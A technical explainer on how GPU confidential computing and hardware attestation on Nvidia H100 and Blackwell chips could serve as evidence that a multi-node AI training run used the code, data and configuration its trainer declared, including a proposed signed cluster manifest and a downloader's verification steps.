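# GPU confidential computing as a witness to entire multi-node training runs

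## How hardware attestation works, and how large models are trained

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that prevent a machine's owner from reading or changing a program running on it. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor and its memory that the rest of the machine's software cannot access. The processor can also sign a statement about the software loaded there. Intel and AMD offer TEEs in their server CPUs. Nvidia added them to its graphics processors (GPUs) with the H100 and released the feature for early access in July 2023.

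Such a statement could also be evidence of how an AI model was made. An organisation that trains a large model (the trainer) may publish the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the finished model) and describe the code and data that produced them. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or someone who downloads the weights, then has to decide whether to believe the description.

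### Why outsiders cannot simply repeat a run

The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it and compare the weights, but most trainers do not publish enough for an outsider to do this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed models, which users reach only through an interface; open-weight models, whose training data may stay secret; and open-source models, which come with data and recipe. Outsiders can repeat the training only for open-source models. Trainers have commercial reasons to withhold their training sets, which *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues) describes as highly confidential and a source of competitive advantage.

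The next obstacle is computing time. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model of about that size on 400 billion tokens, using six servers with eight H100s each for 29.5 days. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, reportedly took more than 10,000 GPUs.

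A verifier with the code, the data and the money to repeat a training run would probably still end up with different weights. Training stores most numbers as floating-point values, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware, while a CPU may add from one end to the other.

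Other differences come from the chips themselves. *Hawkeye* (2026) points to Tensor Cores, the GPU units that multiply matrices, because each design accumulates sums in its own internal structures and formats. Donaghy and colleagues add that hardware varies in whether it rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, that some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, and that random number generators on different platforms produce different sequences from the same seed.

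These discrepancies start in the last digit and grow as training continues. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of a model's starting parameters leads to a vastly different final model. A verifier whose weights don't match the trainer's therefore cannot tell whether the trainer was dishonest or used a different type of GPU. Accepting approximate matches leaves room for small frauds, because a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input.

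Machine-learning frameworks offer a "deterministic mode" that makes a computation repeatable only on the same machine in the same environment. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for the stronger property of getting identical bits on different hardware, which they achieved by computing every sum in one fixed order. Training on their six servers then ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software.

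### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Attestation avoids the rerun. The verifier examines evidence that the hardware produced at the time, and that evidence rests on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A trainer who publishes the hash of a dataset therefore commits to its contents without revealing them, and cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. When hardware records the hash of firmware, software or configuration, the recorded hash is called a measurement.

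A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since. To know whose public key it is, the checker relies on a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to a given person or device. Certificates can form a chain, in which the key named in one certificate is used to verify the next.

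A genuine signature stays valid over time, so an operator (whoever controls the physical machines) could save a report from an honest session and present it again after loading different software. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the device includes it in what it signs.

The nonce shows only that the report was signed recently. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that a device may have generated the values in a report long before signing them. For instance, it may store measurements at boot and wait for a network connection. In a month-long training job, a report signed on the last day can contain measurements taken on the first day.

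### Attestation, step by step

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, imagines giving a program to a colleague he does not trust. The colleague promises to run it inside a TEE but could run it anywhere. Bursell's solution is attestation, which replaces the colleague's promise with a signature from the chip.

1. The machine measures its software as it boots. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, stores the hash and only then starts the bootloader, which does the same for the operating system kernel. No layer may alter the stored record of itself.
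2. The verifier sends a nonce. The device signs the nonce and the measurements together with a protected private key, and the result is the attestation report.
3. The verifier follows the certificates from that key up to the chip maker's root certificate and checks that the maker has revoked none of them.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of acceptable firmware and software. A hash is meaningless by itself, so somebody must first have taken the approved software and recorded what it hashes to.
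5. If everything matches, the verifier or a service acting for it releases something of value to the machine, such as a decryption key or a piece of work.

The chain of measurements starts with read-only code that nothing on the machine measures. The verifier accepts this code because the manufacturer vouches for it. The code, together with the circuitry and key it depends on, is the root of trust.

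Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which appraises the report, from the "relying party", which acts on the verdict, though one organisation can do both. The procedure ends by releasing keys only to machines that pass, which enforces the verdict. In Yeluri and colleagues' design for confidential training, a key service holds the keys to the encrypted model and training data. A machine with the wrong software never receives them, and the application exits.

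Bursell also suggests that a developer could attach the signed measurement, which is in effect a certificate, to the finished model. A user could then trace the model back to the datasets and training program that produced it, even after the session has ended.

### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines, software imitations of whole computers, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is one that runs inside a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it treats the hypervisor, the host's administrators and all attached devices as untrusted.

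An attached device therefore cannot read the CVM's private memory. This matters little for a disk or a network card, because the CVM can encrypt data before passing it on. But a GPU has to hold data unencrypted in its own memory to compute on it, so it has to become part of the protected environment. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this happens on the H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so they modified its open-source drivers to record the exchanges with the chip and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

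Nvidia burns a unique, unchangeable secret, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts in confidential computing (CC) mode, its internal controllers boot in a fixed order, and the hardware accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. The GPU then combines the secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory.

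Next the Nvidia driver, which runs inside the CVM, opens a session with the GPU under a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The two sides carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with a secret of its own. Both arrive at the same number, which an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot work out. From this master secret they derive separate keys for separate channels. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, 32 of which serve the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

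The checks on the GPU then follow the general pattern. Five certificates link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The checking program uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an Nvidia service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU's report can hold 64 measurement records, which the program compares with two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the GPU's built-in firmware. The GPU accepts computing work only after a successful check.

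The GPU's report covers Nvidia's firmware and driver and the state of the chip. It does not cover the operating system in the CVM, for which the CPU produces a separate report, so a verifier needs both. In the scheme that Yeluri and colleagues describe, Intel's verification service issues a nonce, which software in the CVM passes to the GPU through the driver. Intel's service checks the CPU evidence, and Nvidia's checks the GPU evidence. The customer can receive one signed token containing both results. Nvidia's documentation lists three services used to verify the GPU evidence: one verifies reports, one supplies the reference files and one provides the revocation status of certificates.

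Code and data can now move between the CVM and the GPU, usually through a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary host memory that both sides can reach and that anyone in control of the host can read. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that AES-GCM protects these transfers. This cipher encrypts each message and computes a short authentication tag from the encrypted message and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag, and decryption fails if the two differ. Without the tag, an attacker who could not read a message might still corrupt it unnoticed.

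AES-GCM also uses a different 96-bit number for each message. Both sides keep their own count, so an old message fails if someone resends it.

Unlike a signature, an authentication tag can't show a third party which end made it, because both ends hold the same key. The tag lets the CVM and the GPU detect whether anyone between them changed the data, but a recording of their traffic proves nothing to an outsider, who has to rely on signed reports.

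### How training spreads over many GPUs

The protected environment described so far is one CVM with a GPU attached, but a large model needs far more. Its weights alone can exceed the memory of any single GPU. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights.

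In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text (the forward pass). The software then works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which indicate how changing each weight would change the error. It adds up the gradients over the whole batch, typically one to ten million tokens, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Engineers can divide this work among GPUs in several ways, and each sends different data between the GPUs. The sizes below come from the worked examples of Avesani and colleagues, which use a small model of 128 million parameters on eight GPUs, with 32 text sequences in each pass.

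| Kind of parallelism | How the work divides | What GPUs send each other | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Every GPU has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text | Gradients | 256 MB, once per weight update |
| Pipeline | Each GPU has a few consecutive layers | Intermediate results forwards, their gradients backwards | 50 MB each way between neighbours, per pass |
| Tensor | Several GPUs share the arithmetic inside each layer | Partial results of that layer | 50 MB, four times per layer, per pass |
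| Expert | Each GPU has some of the layer's alternative sub-networks ("experts") | Tokens on their way to an expert and back | 44 MB from each GPU, four times per expert layer, per pass |

Large runs combine these methods. Tensor parallelism exchanges data so often that engineers usually keep it inside one server (a node, typically with eight GPUs), where Nvidia's fast NVLink connects the GPUs. Data and pipeline parallelism can use the slower network between nodes. A common variant of data parallelism, which *ZipCCL* (2026) describes as fully sharded, also splits the weights and gradients across the GPUs, so each GPU must collect the missing weights from the others before it computes.

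Most of this traffic takes the form of collectives, operations in which a group of GPUs exchange and combine data together. The central one is all-reduce, which adds up a list of numbers from every GPU and gives every GPU the total. The usual method for large lists arranges the GPUs in a ring. Suppose that GPUs A, B and C have computed these gradients for three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
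|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Each GPU sends only to its neighbour, so A sends to B, B to C and C to A. In the first round, A sends its 1 for weight 1, B sends its 20 for weight 2 and C sends its 300 for weight 3. Each receiver adds its own number for that weight, which gives B 11 for weight 1, C 220 for weight 2 and A 303 for weight 3. In the second round, each GPU passes on its partial sum and the receiver again adds its own number. C then has the full total for weight 1 (111), A for weight 2 (222) and B for weight 3 (333). Two more rounds carry these totals around the ring until every GPU has all three.

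Each GPU has sent four numbers, or 4/3 the size of its original list. In general, with *p* GPUs and a list of size *M*, each GPU sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which is always less than 2*M*. For the 256 MB of gradients in the example above, eight GPUs send 448 MB each at every update.

Rounding differences can enter a run through the order in which the GPUs add their contributions. The total for weight 1 starts at A and the total for weight 2 starts at B, so the GPUs add the contributions to each total in a different order. A ring of another size would change the order again and could change the last digits. If someone on the network altered B's partial sum of 11 on its way to C, all three GPUs would receive the same wrong total, and their copies of the model would still agree with one another.

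### Whom confidential computing usually protects

Nvidia designed CC mode to protect code and data, not to settle disputes about how a model was trained. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, its main goals are that the host cannot read or alter the code and data in the virtual machine and that a probe on the wiring reveals nothing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a similar aim, in which the operator runs the work without being able to see or change it.

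A typical customer might be a hospital that rents GPUs to train a model on patient records. The cloud company owns the building, the servers and the hypervisor. Gu and colleagues' threat model assumes that an attacker in the company's position can take over the host's operating system, tamper with traffic to the GPU, install other firmware or unplug the card. It excludes elaborate physical attacks on the chip and switching the machine off. The hospital chooses the software, checks the attestation reports and hands over its decryption keys if the reports are satisfactory. A verifier who doubts a trainer's claims has to suspect the training program, which the hospital has no reason to do because the program is its own.

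## What evidence of a whole training run would have to show

A trainer can claim, in exact terms, that it started from the weights W₀, ran the code C with a stated configuration on the data D in a stated order, and ended with the weights Wₙ that it has published. The configuration covers everything else that affects the result, such as the number of GPUs, the random seeds and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

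Let Sₖ be the complete state of the run after k steps. It contains the weights, the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. Each step applies C to the current state and the next batch of data, d:

Sₖ₊₁ = C(Sₖ, dₖ₊₁)

W₀ is part of S₀, and Wₙ is part of Sₙ.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines what a proof of such a claim must achieve. An honest trainer should pass the verifier's test with high probability, and a trainer who names a false dataset should fail it with high probability, whatever feasible forgery they attempt. The paper also explains why the claim has to fix the starting weights W₀ and the order of the data D. Otherwise, a trainer could easily invent a false history by claiming that the run started from the finished weights, or could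 construct a batch whose gradient pushes the weights in a desired direction. The verifier therefore needs a rule, agreed before the run, for generating W₀ and ordering D.

Choi and colleagues' verifier retrains parts of the run and compares the results, so it must also allow for hardware noise. Attestation needs no such allowance because it concerns one run on particular chips, and C(Sₖ, dₖ₊₁) is whatever those chips computed, including rounding.

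### Six links and an induction

On a single machine, one signed report can cover the whole claim. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained small models inside a CPU's TEE. Their software hashed the input files as it read them, trained the model and hashed the result. The hardware then signed the hashes of the model, its architecture, the dataset and the configuration together.

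No single chip in a cluster has enough information to sign a statement about the whole training run. Each node reads only its own share of the training text, and its weights depend on numbers it receives from other nodes. The statement therefore has to be broken into six linked claims.

| Link | What has to be true | What a dishonest trainer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every node ran C with the stated configuration | Run C on all nodes but one, and on that one a version that adds a backdoor to the gradients |
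| Membership | Only the listed nodes took part | Connect an extra machine that contributes gradients from undeclared data |
| Messages | Each node received exactly what the other listed nodes sent | Alter partial sums on the network |
| Data | The nodes read D in the stated order | Give honest code different text |
| Continuity | After each restart, the nodes resumed from a state that the run itself had saved | Swap the saved state for weights trained elsewhere |
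| Output | The published file contains Wₙ | Publish other weights beside a faultless record |

An induction shows that the links together support the claim. At the start, every node loads its part of S₀, which the verifier knows. Now suppose that the nodes hold the correct state after k steps. In the next step each node reads the right share of the batch and runs C, so it computes and sends the right numbers. Those numbers arrive unchanged, and nothing arrives from outside the cluster. Every node therefore combines the right inputs, and the nodes together hold Sₖ₊₁. If the machines stop between two steps, they later reload the state they saved. After n steps they hold Sₙ, and the published file matches the weights in it. (A ring all-reduce takes several rounds of messages within one step, and the same reasoning applies to each round.)

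*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses this structure in a protocol that doesn't depend on a TEE. The software records short fingerprints of the state before and after each update. The verifier supplies the initial state, and each update's "after" fingerprint has to match the next update's "before" fingerprint. Liu and Sharma bound the chance that a record containing invalid updates passes, and give a separate bound for a record whose updates are all valid but which does not contain the published weights. The second case is the missing output link in the table.

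*Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, by Chiesa and Tromer, presents an older, general theory of computations spread over parties who do not trust one another. In their scheme, every message carries a proof that its contents and the whole history behind them comply with a given rule.

If one link fails even once, the induction fails completely, because every later state is computed from a wrong one. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a forgery that changes only a few data points, such as a planted backdoor. Attestation could in principle cover every step, which is its main advantage over checking a sample. But the links have to hold on every node for the entire run.

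### The trainer as the suspect

A verifier of training claims, unlike the hospital that rents GPUs, has to distrust the author of the software, who may also own the machines. Duddu and colleagues therefore assume that the model provider controls its whole platform, including the operating system and the hypervisor, except for the TEE.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption for a CVM with an H100. Its adversary chooses which disk image the hypervisor loads, and might choose one with a backdoor that helps it lie about the dataset. The CPU's report contains a measurement of the image, which would reveal the swap.

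*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the trainer as a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a trainer wants clean reports for a run that did not match its description, and has no reason to crash the run or steal from it.

Secrecy matters much less in this setting, because the trainer already has the data and the weights and would learn little from reading the CVM's memory. But the evidence would be worthless if the trainer could change that memory unnoticed. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. It proposes an environment called an exclave that protects only integrity, so its guarantees hold even if the operator reads everything inside it. The only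 remaining secret is the key that signs reports, which is held by a separate security processor.

Ordinary TEEs hold more secrets that could leak. Guo and colleagues describe a participant who extracts the session key of an encrypted connection from its own TEE through a side channel (an indirect leak, such as one through timing) and then impersonates the TEE. A trainer might not need a side channel, since it writes the guest software and could make it export the key. The verifier has to establish that nothing in the software image exports the key, and that the image gives the trainer's staff no way to log in and change things during the run.

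An owner of the machines can also attack the chips with physical tools. Whether this would let the owner forge reports depends on the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, as does *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework for tracing a model's history from data preparation to deployment.

### What a genuine report leaves open

The usual attestation report describes a machine at the moment it started. Guo and colleagues argue that such evidence is hard to relate to the finished model. If a participant skips cleaning its data in one round of training, the report from launch is still the same. A verifier can infer later behaviour only by reasoning about the software. If the hardware isolated the CVM, and the software in it could only train on dataset D, then it trained on D. The verifier cannot make that inference if the operating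 system can download and start other programs.

One remedy is for the software to request further reports as it works. A CPU report has a field, which Intel calls REPORTDATA, that software in the CVM can fill. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system fills it with the name of the operation, the requester's challenge and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The hardware authenticates the field together with the CVM's measurement.

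Guo and colleagues' signed records likewise contain hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. An auditor builds a graph by connecting two records wherever an output hash in one equals an input hash in the other. If someone changes the data in transit, the hashes differ and the connection is missing. If a participant skips a step, the graph has the wrong shape. Withholding a record also leaves a visible inconsistency.

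The hardware's signature shows that software with a certain measurement supplied the hashes in the field. The hardware does not check whether the hashes are correct, so they are only as reliable as that software.

A genuine report about C also doesn't show that C is harmless. A chip hashes a program that plants a backdoor just as it hashes any other, and if the trainer supplies both the program and the reference value, a match shows only that the trainer ran the program it named. Somebody still has to read C to judge whether it is harmless. In Duddu and colleagues' design, an endorser certifies which properties a program with a given measurement may attest, and verifiers disregard statements from programs without that certification.

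Proof of one training run also doesn't show that the trainer did no others. Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that at least one execution of the code turned the given inputs into the given outputs. A trainer could train ten models from ten seeds and present the record of the one it preferred, unless it had committed to a seed beforehand. It could also train a second, undeclared model on other machines. Shavit's proposal for enforcing limits on training shows what it would take to rule that out. Chips would occasionally log a copy of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match each logged copy to a declared run. Chip-producing countries would keep count of the chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Proof of the declared runs is one part of that system, which would still need the logs, the inspections and the chip count.

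### Joining 136,448 reports

A run on 256 nodes with eight H100s each uses 2,048 GPUs. In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for such servers, one CVM controls all eight GPUs and the four switch chips that connect them, and attestation measures the configuration of both. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the same counts in its sample output. Each node therefore has 13 reports, one for each GPU and switch chip and one from the CPU on the CVM. If the run stops and restarts 40 times, it has 41 starts.

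| | Calculation | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 8 GPUs + 4 switches + 1 CVM | 13 |
| One start | 13 × 256 | 3,328 |
| Whole run | 3,328 × 41 | 136,448 |

If all these reports are genuine and show approved software, the verifier knows that 256 servers started correctly 41 times. The reports don't show that the servers worked on the same job, that no 257th server took part, or that the second start continued the work of the first.

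Nvidia's tools solve a smaller version of this problem, limited to one server. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, its Protected PCIe verifier gathers evidence from each GPU and switch, compares the results with a policy file and then checks that the devices are securely connected in the expected arrangement. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single request, but this does not connect one server to another.

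Research systems also do not yet cover training across servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each node could return proofs for its part of the dataset, but leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Spoczynski and colleagues leave attestation between nodes to future work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cites the technical and deployment difficulties of extending TEE verification across distributed accelerators. Its method runs training on ordinary hardware and then recomputes selected parts in TEEs.

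A signed cluster manifest could fill the gap. It is a list of the nodes and of what they are about to run, and existing cryptographic tools are enough to build one:

1. Each CVM generates a key pair when it starts and never exports the private key. It collects the reports of its twelve devices, using a nonce derived from its public key. It then requests its own report and puts in the software-supplied field a hash of the public key, the twelve device reports, the run's identifier and the number of the start. The node's 13 reports now belong together.
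2. A coordinating program gathers the bundles from all 256 nodes and writes the manifest. For each node it lists the public key and the node's position in the cluster. For the run it gives the hashes of C, the configuration, the dataset and the starting state, along with the hash of the previous manifest.
3. Every node checks the bundles and signs the manifest with its private key. This has to be a separate step, because a report cannot contain the hash of a list that already includes the report.
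4. The nodes open connections only to holders of the listed keys. Each pair carries out a signed key exchange and derives session keys from it, which ties those session keys to the two nodes' reports.
5. When the start ends, the nodes sign a closing record with the number of the last step and the hash of the state they saved. The next manifest has to give the same hash as its starting state.

The device reports alone would not prove that the GPUs were attached to this confidential virtual machine (CVM), because a GPU elsewhere could sign the same nonce. To show the attachment, Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on the key exchange between the CVM and the GPU, which binds later traffic between the two to the attested chip.

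The manifest supports the membership and message links indirectly. A recording of the traffic proves nothing to an outsider, who has to reason from the code instead. Every listed node ran C, and C discards any message that lacks a valid tag from a listed node, so no other message can have entered the sums. This argument covers only traffic inside these sessions, so the manifest provides no evidence about any gradients sent over an unprotected cable.

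Restarts complicate the chain. After a failure, engineers may resume from a state saved well before the last step, and a dishonest trainer could use the same freedom to discard stretches of training it disliked. Those stretches would remain on record if the trainer had to enter each manifest in an outside append-only log before the nodes began work. Anyone with permission can add entries to such a log, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Spoczynski and colleagues use a log of this kind and assume that its operator is honest.

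### What a downloader would receive and check

Someone who downloads the weights two years after the run cannot send a nonce to the training machines, which by then are doing other work. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp when the verifier is absent during the computation. The log also helps, because the trainer must have produced each entry no later than the entry's date.

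With the weights, the trainer would publish a package containing:

- the code C, the configuration and instructions for rebuilding the disk image, so that others can reproduce its hash;
- W₀, or the seed and program that generate it;
- the dataset, or a commitment to it if the data is secret;
- the 41 manifests and closing records, with proof that the log contains them;
- the 136,448 reports, with their certificates and the reference values for approved firmware;
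- a final signed record that gives the hash of Wₙ.

Chantasantitam and colleagues have their verifier check the signature on a report, then its freshness, then the measurements of the software and the GPU, and only then the hashes of inputs and outputs. For a whole run, the downloader could work through the package as follows:

1. Hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the final record. This is the cheapest test, and if it fails the rest of the package concerns some other model.
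2. Check the signature, certificates and date of every report, and compare its measurements with the reference values.
3. Confirm that each manifest has 13 reports for each of its 256 nodes, that no device appears twice and that every node signed.
4. Follow the saved states backwards through the 40 restarts to W₀.
5. Compare the hashes of C, the configuration and D with the trainer's public description.
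6. Read C, or find a trustworthy person who has.

Few downloaders would do all this themselves. Spoczynski and colleagues expect users to delegate the work to a verification service, and one auditor could check the reports once and sign the result for everyone. Reading C is harder to delegate than checking signatures, because it requires judgement about what the code might do. If the data is secret, the commitment becomes useful when the trainer shows the data to a regulator, who can check it against the commitment.

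A gap in the evidence package would leave the claim unproven, but it wouldn't show that the trainer lied. Guo and colleagues promise only that a claim which passes verification is true. They don't promise that evidence will always be available, because a participant can always prevent its creation. This is demanding for honest trainers. If one node's report is missing from the 23rd start, the induction stops there, and the verifier has to take the trainer's word for everything trained afterwards.

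Honest trainers could also fail the first test if they convert the model before release, as they often do. They might merge the pieces held on different GPUs into one file, or quantize the model (store each weight with fewer bits). Either conversion changes the hash, so it needs its own signed record, with Wₙ as the input and the released file as the output. Chantasantitam and colleagues define such records for quantization and for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The downloader would check these records before checking the training run itself.

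## What is protected inside one server

The 13 reports from a node identify its devices and the firmware they started with. They don't show whether someone could have altered the data moving between those devices. That depends on the GPUs' generation and the mode they ran in. Nvidia has released one multi-GPU mode for its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and another for the later Blackwell chips (such as the B200). Only the Blackwell mode encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs.

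### When each mode became usable

| Mode | What one CVM controls | Driver series | Usable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One H100 or, later, one H200 | 550 | February 2024 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight H100s or H200s and four switches | 570 | About February 2025 |
| Blackwell, single GPU | One B200 | 580 | August 2025 |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to eight B200s, with encrypted NVLink | 590 | About January 2026 |

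According to NVIDIA, the single-GPU mode left private preview with driver 550, and Protected PCIe became generally available with driver 570. The revision history in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) helps date these steps. The guide reached its general-release version in February 2024, gained multi-GPU instructions in February 2025 and added Blackwell in January 2026.

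Nvidia described eight-GPU confidential computing on Blackwell as supported before its drivers allowed it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a Blackwell mode with eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink among those the company "currently supports". The same month, NVIDIA (2025) wrote in the release notes for driver 580.65.06 that each CVM could use only one Blackwell GPU and that this limit was temporary. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not show up in a CVM with eight GPUs. Someone replied that the feature would arrive in an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590.

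NVIDIA documents the newer B300 less clearly. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026) describes multi-GPU support on the B200 and B300 and reports tests on a B300 server. The tests used driver 595.71.05, released on 28 April 2026 (NVIDIA, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, 2026). But NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the hardware table for its confidential container software, lists the B200 and omits the B300.

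These dates limit which past runs can have evidence. Before 2025, no trainer using generally released drivers could have produced the 13 reports per node in the earlier example.

### What protects each path

| Path | Encrypted | Protected against changes | Covered by a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of the CVM | Yes | By access control | Yes, from the CPU |
| PCIe, between CPU and GPU | Yes | By an authentication tag | Yes, from CPU and GPU |
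| GPU memory, H100 and H200 | No | By access control | Yes, from the GPU |
| GPU memory, B200 | Not according to Nvidia's documents | By access control | Yes, from the GPU |
| NVLink, Protected PCIe | No | No | Only the devices at each end |
| NVLink, Blackwell | Yes | Nvidia describes encryption, not a tag | Only the devices at each end |
| Switches, Protected PCIe | No, they handle plain data | By their approved firmware | Yes, from each switch |
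| Switches, Blackwell | They carry encrypted data | Depends on the NVLink encryption | Nvidia mentions only GPU and CPU evidence |

A report "covers" a path in this table if it identifies the firmware and settings of the devices involved. No report contains a record of the data that passed along the path.

The single-GPU modes have no NVLink rows because they do not allow direct traffic between GPUs. An operator can still run several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU, but every gradient must then travel through the CPU. This helps a verifier, because the data carries a tag between the GPU and its CVM, and the CVMs can add their own tags when they send it to each other. The oldest mode can therefore give better evidence about messages than Protected PCIe, although it is a poor way to train a large model.

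The CPU's access control keeps the host out of the CVM's memory, but it does not by itself detect physical tampering with the memory modules. Intel offers an additional memory integrity setting, but Nertney's example configuration for Intel servers disables it.

An operator who is also the trainer can choose the GPU's mode, because Nertney's tools switch it with a privileged command from the host. A developer mode called "devtools" keeps the encrypted paths but opens the GPU's performance counters. A GPU in this mode will accept a training job, but the attestation check will fail because the attestation report shows the mode.

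The check is also optional in the normal mode. The driver refuses work until a "ready" flag is set on the GPU. Nvidia's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but Nvidia also lets users set it by hand. This is harmless for the hospital that rents a GPU, since it would only be deceiving itself. But a trainer who controls the software in the CVM could skip the check and still use the GPU, so the verifier needs the signed report as evidence that the GPU passed.

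### Is Blackwell's memory encrypted?

A data-centre GPU keeps weights and gradients in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Published accounts agree that the H100 does not encrypt HBM, but they disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs do. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, a Blackwell GPU related to the B200, adds encryption for both HBM and NVLink. They did not test this, because no cloud company then offered the chip in a confidential configuration.

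NVIDIA's documents support the part of that statement about NVLink but not the part about HBM. In the release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA describes the B200 and a smaller Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, in adjacent entries with almost the same wording, but it mentions encrypting traffic between the GPU and its external memory only for the RTX PRO 6000. That difference makes engineering sense, since the smaller card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires.

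A verifier should treat the B200's HBM as access-controlled and unencrypted, because the release notes don't mention HBM encryption. One sentence in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper does mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But that sentence is about what happens to keys when a hypervisor cuts off a CVM, and it applies equally to Hopper, whose HBM is unencrypted. It is therefore too imprecise to establish that the B200 encrypts its HBM.

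According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in CC mode blocks every route to the customer's data from the server's baseboard management controller, a small second computer through which technicians can control the machine remotely. The controller can read only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables the debugging port that engineers use to inspect chips.

Whether HBM is encrypted matters less to a verifier than to a customer with secrets, because encryption alone would not stop someone from changing the weights. The memory would also need an authentication check, and Nvidia documents none for HBM on either GPU generation.

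### How data crosses the bounce buffer

The path between CPU and GPU is the best protected in the table. Suppose the training program has prepared a batch of text in the CVM's private memory and has to move it to the GPU.

1. The driver sets aside some of the CVM's memory as a bounce buffer and marks those pages as shared. The CPU blocks devices from every other page of the CVM, so the GPU cannot fetch the batch from its original place.
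2. The driver encrypts the batch under a session key and the current message number, computes the authentication tag and writes both to the bounce buffer. The host can read and overwrite this area, but it finds only ciphertext there.
3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext and the tag across the PCIe bus.
4. The GPU computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and its own count of messages. If the tags differ, decryption fails and the GPU reports an error.
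5. If they match, the GPU places the decrypted batch in its protected memory, and both sides advance their counts.

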